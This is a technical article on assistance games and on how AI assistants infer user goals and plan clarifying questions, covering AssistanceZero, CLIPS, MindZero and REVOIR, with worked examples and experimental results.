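In the game, the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each block it places or breaks correctly and loses 1 for each mistake. Placing a block that is right with probability p therefore earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, which caused trouble for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that building loses points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

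### Learning to predict the goal

AssistanceZero's network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step. It has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward from this point on.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
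- The user-action head gives a probability for each action the user could take next.

Applying Bayes' rule would require calculating the probability of the user's action under every possible house. The goal head avoids that calculation by learning from examples. The training program has access to the true house, so it can penalize each prediction by −log p, where p is the probability the head gave to the correct block. The average penalty is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities given the history. In the drinks example, if answers are right 55 percent of the time, a head trained on enough games would learn to give the named drink a probability of 0.55.

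In each round of training, Laidlaw and colleagues run 256 games in parallel for 64 steps and choose the assistant's actions by tree search. They adjust the policy head to match the search's choices and the value head to match the rewards that followed. They train the other two heads on the true houses and the user's moves. The updated network guides the next round of searches. After 500 rounds, the assistant has taken about 8 million steps.

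The goal head tended to overfit to recent houses, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Removing this penalty reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 percent, and removing the network's memory reduced it to about zero.

The predictions also depend on the simulated user. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people and compared several user models. Models trained only to maximize reward predicted people's moves badly and built much too fast. A model trained only to imitate people built too slowly, finishing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80 percent. The researchers chose piKL, which combines imitation with tree search and finished 75 percent.

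### One simulation

The search builds a tree of histories, as POMCP does, but it never draws a goal:

1. At history h, choose the assistant's action with the highest Q(h, a) + c · P(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the action's average reward so far, P is its probability from the policy head, and N counts visits.
2. Draw the user's action from the user-action head.
3. Add both actions to the history, which becomes h′, and work out the new situation.
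4. Estimate the reward for this step from the goal head.
5. Repeat until the history is new. Then run the network on it and use the value head's estimate where POMCP would use a rollout.
6. Update the averages for the actions chosen along the way.

The policy head matters because the game has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a small fraction are valid at any moment. The user-action head outputs probabilities that account for every house the user might want, so a branch can't end up with one goal just because only one simulation reached it. POMCP had this problem with continuous joystick readings.

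The estimated reward in step 4 is

Σ p(g | h′) · R(x, u, a, g)

where the sum runs over all possible houses. In practice, the reward depends only on the cells that the user and the assistant change, so the planner needs the probabilities for at most two cells.

### How the search can value information

The goal prediction in this formula depends on h′, which includes the simulated user's latest action, and the network makes a new prediction at every new history. Simulated user actions therefore change the belief further down the tree, so the search can credit an assistant action for what it is likely to reveal about the goal.

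Suppose ten cells in a row are either all stone or all empty in the user's goal, with equal probability. Placing a stone block in any of them now earns 0 on average. Suppose also that the user's next move will show which it is, because the user will either place the first stone or start work elsewhere. If the user places a stone, the assistant can add the other nine and earn 9. Otherwise it leaves the cells empty and earns 0. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 on average, before any discount for delay. A search that kept the original prediction after that move would still value each of the nine blocks at 0.

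If the user is about to work on the roof regardless of how the wall should look, the prediction stays at 0.5 and waiting gets no such credit, although QMDP would still assign it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a less noisy estimate for this game. It uses the new prediction, from h′, to reward the user's action and the old one, from h, to reward the assistant's. The user's action is evidence about the house, and only the new prediction takes that evidence into account. If a simulated user places a stone in the uncertain row, the old prediction would give that action a value of 0, although people usually place blocks where they belong. The assistant doesn't know the house when it acts, so its action provides no such evidence.

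This works well only if the heads are consistent. By Bayes' rule, the predictions after each possible user action must average to the current prediction, but separately trained heads may violate this. If the current probability of a block is 0.5 and the later predictions average 0.6, placing the block later appears to earn 0.2 even if the assistant learns nothing. A builder can check for this error by averaging the predictions over many simulated user actions.

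Giving each cell its own probability also loses information about how the cells are related. If two cells each have a 0.5 probability of containing an object, they could always match or always differ. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) notes that a network given only the separate probabilities must choose the same action in both cases. AssistanceZero largely avoids this problem because its policy and value heads use the history directly. After the user places one stone, the goal head can also raise the probability of the other nine together. But the separate probabilities wouldn't be enough to calculate a reward that depended on combinations of blocks, for example if a door were useless without a wall around it.

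### How far ahead the value extends

The search used 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in tests. Each simulation adds one history, so the test tree can't reach more than 20 steps ahead and usually reaches far fewer. The value head has to account for any benefit of information that comes later than that. It is trained on games in which the assistant didn't know which house was the goal, so its estimates can reflect the reward lost by remaining uncertain.

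Training discounts rewards by 5 percent per step, so a block placed correctly 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one placed now. In the drinks example with 100 servings, the same discount per serving would reduce the value of an answer from 200 to about 40. A developer who wants an assistant to learn lasting preferences would need a weaker discount, even if the search and the predictions were perfect.

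### Results with simulated and real users

The table shows results averaged over 1,000 games in houses the assistant had not seen in training. The user in these games was a model trained by imitation.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
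| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero cut the user's building actions by 21 percent, and the pair completed more of the house. The best version of PPO used a reward that counted only the assistant's own actions, instead of the shared reward, and had extra training on which block types to place. Adding a goal-prediction task to that version reduced the assistant's share from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. So learning to predict the house was not enough to make PPO useful, which suggests that planning with the predictions mattered too.

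Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant trained with the piKL user model on 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

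The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict building moves from 10,000 simulated games, then learned from only nine recorded games with an expert assistant, so its low rating is weak evidence that imitation would do badly with more data. This limitation doesn't affect the comparison with building alone.

### Removing the search

Turning off the search in tests made no measurable difference, because the policy head had already learned to copy the search's choices. Developers can therefore do the heavy computation for planning during training and run only the network when the assistant is helping the user. For computers without a graphics processor, PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, the guide to the game's code, suggests a single simulation, which amounts to sampling from the policy head. Running only the network could also suit a robot arm that has to choose a movement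 every 20 milliseconds, if the network is fast enough.

Search was still necessary in training, since the policy head had nothing else to copy. A much larger search might also outperform the policy head, because the test compared it with a search of only 20 simulations, guided by that same head. The test also used a simulated user of the kind the assistant had trained with. More search might help with an unfamiliar user, but it would rely on the same goal and user-action heads, so errors in those heads would affect it too.

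### Corrections but no questions

The assistant in these tests could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It could learn by waiting and watching, or from the user's corrections. In one game on the project page for *AssistanceZero*, the assistant built stone walls one block too high. The user broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest. Participants in the study praised its ability to learn from corrections.

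A wrong block lowers the score by 1, but breaking it earns the 1 back, so such corrections lose the pair only time. The assistant could therefore place a block it is unsure about to see whether the user removes it, though the user might mind the extra work. The study didn't establish whether the assistant ever did this on purpose. A useful test would be to train another assistant whose search keeps the goal prediction fixed after each simulated user action, and see whether it waits less or places fewer doubtful blocks.

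AssistanceZero could not ask questions in words, so the results don't show whether it would ask at the right time. Adding questions to its list of actions would also require a user model that can answer them. The recorded games contain no examples of questions or answers, because the players could communicate only by watching each other.

### Letting a model propose the goals

Even the goal head needs a fixed format, with one block type per cell, and many requests have no such format. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, then rules out dairy. The system uses a language model to propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs, and it keeps the sets that win most of their comparisons. Ma and colleagues don't claim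 that the method is optimal. The win rates of competing sets also needn't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities, and a planner can't use them directly to calculate an expected cost.

*MindZero* trains a model to propose several goals and give each a probability. For N proposed goals with probabilities q, the training score is

Σ q(g) · log[ P(actions | g) · P(g) ] − Σ q(g) · log q(g)

For a given list of goals, this score is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule within the list. Training needs examples of behavior but no record of what people wanted. The term P(g) discourages implausible goals. Without it, the model could explain almost any action by proposing a goal that included every object in the house.

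In simulated household tasks, a helper using the best MindZero model sped up the work by 19.1 percent. The speedup fell to 10.3 percent when the model proposed only one goal. In a study with 12 people, MindZero sped up the work by 19.7 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same language model without MindZero training.

An assistant with a good list of goals still needs a good rule for acting on it. *MindZero* describes a rule that averages the actions suited to each goal, while QMDP averages each action's loss across the goals. If tea and coffee are equally likely, averaging actions means serving each half the time, with an expected loss of 2. QMDP would serve hot chocolate, with an expected loss of 1. Neither rule accounts for the value of gathering information, although the household tests used a separate planner designed to allow for uncertainty.

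Other follow-up work leaves the problem of large goal sets open or avoids it. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the number of hidden states, so they are impractical if each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses is a separate state. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces an open-source assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and retrains on recordings of its users' games, but reports no test results. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) drops goal inference. Its assistant completes text that a language model can easily predict, such as routine code, and leaves the less predictable choices to the user. This assistant needs no list of goals, but it cannot work out when a question would be worth asking.

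In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and conversations in natural language. Their own method keeps a short list of goals proposed by a language model and estimates the value of a question from that list. This brings back the danger of missing particles, because if every proposed goal calls for the same action, a question will look worthless even when the user wants something that isn't on the list.

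## Planning when to ask in words

In most of the examples so far, asking has a fixed penalty and gets a true answer. But a user who replies in words may misunderstand the question, make a mistake or say "whatever you think". An assistant that plans its questions therefore needs a model of how people answer, as well as a belief about what they want.

### What a question adds to the model

For each question q, a builder has to specify a penalty c(q), the possible answers y, and the probability P(y | q, g) of each answer for each goal. Bayes' rule then uses an answer in the same way as a push on a joystick. Let A(b) be the lowest expected cost if the assistant acts on belief b and asks nothing more. The net benefit of asking q once and then acting is

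A(b) − Σ P(y) · A(b_y) − c(q)

where the sum runs over the answers, P(y) is the probability of answer y under the current belief, and b_y is the belief after hearing it.

In the drinks example, A is 10 at even odds. If the user's answer is right with probability r, the assistant expects to lose 20(1 − r) on the five servings after asking, so a question with a penalty of 3 is worth asking if r is above 0.65. If the user says "whatever you think" a fifth of the time, regardless of which drink they want, and otherwise answers truthfully, the value of the answer falls from 10 to 8.

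The penalty can also depend on the situation. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which is about asking questions during long tasks, cites Adamczyk and Bailey's finding that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption comes. A question should therefore carry a higher penalty while the user is pouring boiling water than a minute later.

### Suggested actions as evidence

People often tell an assistant what to do without explaining why. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) shows how to treat such advice as evidence. In its example, a pilot knows there is another aircraft to the left, but an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The pilot doesn't have to obey, but should consider what would make a left turn sensible, such as high ground ahead.

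Their method multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the probability that the adviser would make this suggestion in that state. They offer two models of the adviser. In the first, the adviser suggests the best action with probability τ and otherwise picks another at random. The second is the Boltzmann model, with λ in place of β. Both use action values from the agent's own policy, so the builder doesn't have to study the adviser first.

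The same update works for a user's goal. In an earlier example, the user wanted coffee with probability 0.4 and green or black tea with probability 0.3 each, and the assistant could switch on the kettle or the coffee machine. If the user says "put the kettle on" and τ is 0.9, the probability of coffee falls to 0.07. The two teas remain equally likely, because the kettle is right for both.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in simulation, using policies that the SARSOP solver had computed in advance. In Tag, an agent chases an opponent that it can see only when they are in the same square. The agent averaged −10.7 alone and −1.8 with an adviser who knew where the opponent was. An agent that simply obeyed the adviser did about as well, at −1.6. But in a version of the rover problem with four rocks, the obedient agent needed 8.4 suggestions that differed from its own plan to score 16.9.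 An agent that updated its belief scored 16.4 with only 2.8 such suggestions, and each suggestion also improved its later decisions. An agent using the method could still beat one working alone when more than half of the suggestions were random.

But the policy is for an agent without an adviser, and suggestions change only the agent's belief. The agent therefore can't request advice or plan to be where advice would be useful. The method also assumes that the adviser wants the same outcome as the agent, so a malicious adviser could mislead the agent.

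### An adviser of unknown reliability

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) treat the adviser's reliability as hidden too, and let the agent ask for a suggestion. Reliability is a parameter λ with five possible values, from 0 for an adviser who suggests actions at random to 10 for one who nearly always suggests the best action. They first solve the problem without the option to ask, which gives the action values used to model the adviser. They then use SARSOP to solve the larger problem that includes asking. The resulting policy looks ahead properly, because it accounts for the later decisions that advice would improve and for what the advice would reveal about the adviser.

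In this version of Tag, asking uses up a turn while the opponent keeps moving. The table gives averages per game over 10,000 simulations of 15 games each.

| Agent | Score, random adviser | Requests | Score, good adviser (λ = 5) | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 | 0 |
| Assumes a good adviser | −15.01 | 21.57 | −7.34 | 3.53 |
| Learns the reliability | −11.28 | 0.33 | −7.36 | 3.22 |
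| Learns, and expects it to change | −12.64 | 5.75 | −7.41 | 3.04 |

When the adviser was random, the agent that assumed a good adviser asked more than 21 times per game and learned nothing. The agent that learned the adviser's reliability made about five requests over all 15 games. The agent that expected the reliability to change kept checking, much as Macindoe's sidekick did when it assumed that the human might switch robbers. Learning didn't eliminate needless questions, though. With a poor but not quite random adviser (λ = 1), the agent that expected change asked 5.29 times per game and scored −11.01, slightly worse than never asking.

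The drinks example shows why hidden reliability changes the decision to ask again. Suppose the answers are either always right or completely random, with equal probability, and each question carries a penalty of 1. One answer is then right with probability 0.75. An assistant that treats every answer as independently 75 percent reliable keeps asking until one drink has been named two more times than the other. An assistant that treats reliability as hidden asks once and serves the drink named, because a matching second answer wouldn't change its choice and a conflicting one would only show that the answers were random. If the answers are random, the first assistant asks four questions on average and has a total expected loss of 14, compared with 11 for the second. If the answers are always right, the first loses 2 and the second loses 1.

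An agent can also ask too little. In the rover problem with four rocks, each request carried a penalty of 1, and the agents that had to learn the adviser's reliability never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. With that excellent adviser, an agent that assumed its adviser was good scored 11.8, while an agent working alone scored 10.2. The learning agents could find out how good the adviser was only by asking, but under their initial belief the first request seemed not worth the penalty. A plan that gave more weight to later games with the same adviser might have included a trial request.

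### Working out what an instruction means

An instruction such as "pass me the red key" is also a suggested action, but it leaves out details that the speaker expects the listener to fill in. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers these details. CLIPS assumes that the user has a joint plan for the user and the assistant, and mentions a few of its important steps. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely the user's words would be as a description of some of its steps. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the user's movements. If there are three red keys, the direction the user is walking may show which one they need.

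Like Javdani and colleagues' robot, CLIPS doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the user's goal. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still so far that the user wanted something it couldn't help with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use QMDP to choose CLIPS's actions, averaging over joint plans as well as goals. CLIPS estimates the costs by search during the interaction, and each estimate is for the case where both partners follow the joint plan. In their tests, CLIPS's belief also stayed fixed after the user gave the instruction.

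The rule worked well in those tests. In 30 puzzles with locked doors and four possible gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the instruction and 0.31 for one that used only the user's movements. Plans with these two versions were 1.26 and 1.68 times as long. CLIPS could also find compromises. When the user asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems the user might want.

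CLIPS can't ask questions, and adding them to its list of actions would not be enough to make it ask when it should. Suppose two red keys are equally likely to be the right one and lie four steps away in opposite directions. Asking a question takes as long as two steps. Fetching the wrong key wastes eight steps, so guessing wastes four on average, and the assistant should ask. But QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the right key after its next step. A step in the wrong direction then wastes only two steps, so moving wastes one on average. That is less than the two steps a question takes, so the assistant moves without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would need to plan over its future beliefs to ask clarifying questions.

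### Scoring questions by what they reveal

Language models can propose questions and simulate the replies, so a system can plan questions without listing every goal in advance. Many systems score a question by its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce entropy. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes a system that simulates future answers and asks the question with the highest immediate gain. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse this greedy choice can be than planning the whole sequence of questions.

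This works well when the whole task is to identify something, as in Twenty Questions. For an assistant, it causes the same problem as the information bonus, which made the assistant ask about the user's favorite color before serving tea.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that partly avoids this error, because it measures uncertainty about the response to the user. Several language models respond to the request before and after a simulated reply to the clarifying question. The method groups their responses by meaning and measures how much the reply reduces the entropy of the groups. The favorite-color question would score close to zero, since the answer wouldn't change which drink the models recommended. But like action entropy, this score doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong response would be. The method also evaluates only one question and reply at a time.

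### Scoring questions by what they change

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the net benefit formula directly. Their system prompts a language model to estimate the probability of each goal, then to predict how a user with each goal would answer a candidate yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. It adds each simulated answer to the conversation and prompts the model for new probabilities. The system then asks the question with the highest net benefit, or acts if no question has a positive net benefit.

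This rule counts every later decision that a single answer would improve, so in the drinks example the assistant asks at a penalty of 3, which it wouldn't do under QMDP. The rule also treats each question as the last. If acting ends the interaction and the probabilities are right, it never overestimates the benefit of asking, because the assistant could ask once and then act. On average, following the rule therefore can't do worse than never asking.

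But in one of the tests, it did. The system had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives for each penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. Unless this was chance, the system was overestimating what its questions would achieve.

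Inconsistent probabilities could cause this. Suppose a language model gives tea a probability of 0.6 but raises it to 0.7 after any reply to the question about the user's favorite color, only because the conversation is longer. The estimated loss over five servings then falls from 8 to 6, so the useless question appears to be worth 2. Averaging the new probabilities over the simulated answers would reveal the error, as with AssistanceZero's predictions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

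### The same planner with two scores

The best-designed comparison of the two kinds of score comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan. Their planner, REVOIR, keeps five guesses about what the user means and considers five questions at a time. It simulates a reply to each question for each guess, then estimates how good its final answer would be after that reply. It also penalizes messages that exceed a word limit. For the comparison, the researchers replaced answer quality with information gain and left the rest of the planner the same.

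The test set contained 380 cases of ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and judged the final answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the tightest and loosest word limits. The last two columns cover runs in which the user could correct a wrong answer, and their counts include those corrections.

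| Method | Questions | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, tight limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, loose limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Prompted model, no planner | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
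| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

Extra questions that fail to improve the answers are a reasonable measure of needless asking, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not label individual questions as needless. When they doubled an intermediate word limit, the information-gain planner asked almost four more questions per conversation (9.1, up from 5.3), but correctness fell slightly, from 0.540 to 0.536. REVOIR also asked some needless questions. Its last increase, from 4.4 to 5.6 questions, raised correctness by only 0.002.

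REVOIR also took possible corrections into account. With the loose limit, it asked 5.6 questions when its answer ended the conversation, but only 2.6 when the user could correct it. In the drinks example, asking was likewise less worthwhile when the user reacted to servings.

REVOIR's advantage over simple prompting is less clear. Llama-3.1-8B without a planner did about as well as REVOIR with a similar number of questions and less than a sixth as much text. Another method took 20 responses from the model at each turn and asked or answered by majority vote. It had the highest correctness of any method, 0.564, when the answer ended the conversation, but it used far more text than REVOIR. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat the prompted versions in that setting.

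Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered at once, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that asked questions. It often covered every likely interpretation, for example by listing all the actors who had played Santa. Such a list is a compromise that suits several goals, like hot chocolate in the drinks example, and the judge did not penalize its length.

All the users in these tests were simulated. In a check with nine people, the participants judged that 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user had rejected were good enough. Real users might therefore need fewer clarifications than the tests suggest.

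A second test, in a simulated kitchen, measured how many of a user's hidden preferences the assistant satisfied when it made breakfast. For users whose preferences were not among the examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 percent with an average of 2.0 questions. A system that always asked satisfied 50.8 percent with 22.4 questions, and one trained to ask satisfied 42.9 percent with 9.5.

The form of the belief also made a large difference. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 percent when it kept a separate probability for each preference, but only 33.0 percent when each guess had to be a complete set of preferences. Five or six complete guesses can easily leave out the true combination.

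### Planning more than one question ahead

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe REVOIR as myopic because it considers only one question at a time. Suppose the assistant in the drinks example gives tea a probability of 0.8, and answers are right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the user says "coffee", the assistant then considers tea and coffee equally likely, so serving tea is still at least as good as serving coffee after either answer. A planner that looks one question ahead therefore never asks, however small the penalty for asking.

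But two answers of "coffee" would make coffee the more likely drink. If the assistant asks a second question only when the first answer is "coffee", it asks 1.32 questions on average and reduces the expected loss from the servings by 1.92. This plan is worthwhile if the penalty per question is below about 1.45.

Looking further ahead can also change which question to ask first. In a perfect game of Twenty Questions, the best question always halves the possibilities, so a planner loses nothing by looking only one question ahead. A language model may not find a sensible question that halves them. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 continued an animal-guessing game after different first questions. Choosing the first question for its immediate information gain left 28.0 possibilities on average after two questions, while choosing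 it for the expected gain over two questions left 25.8. After three questions, choosing for immediate gain left 20.3, while choosing for the expected gain over three questions left 18.0.

*Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) searches over sequences of questions and gives a bonus for asking useful questions early. It also describes an earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, which passes information-gain rewards back through a tree of questions. Such searches can find pairs of questions that are useful only together, but a reward for information doesn't measure how much the answers would help the user. The SARSOP policies in *Learning to Trust* account for both later questions and the cost of mistakes, but only in problems small enough to list every state.

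A builder could extend REVOIR's calculation to two questions, but this would take much more computation. With five questions and five guesses, REVOIR simulates 25 replies per decision. Considering a second question after each reply would add 625 more.
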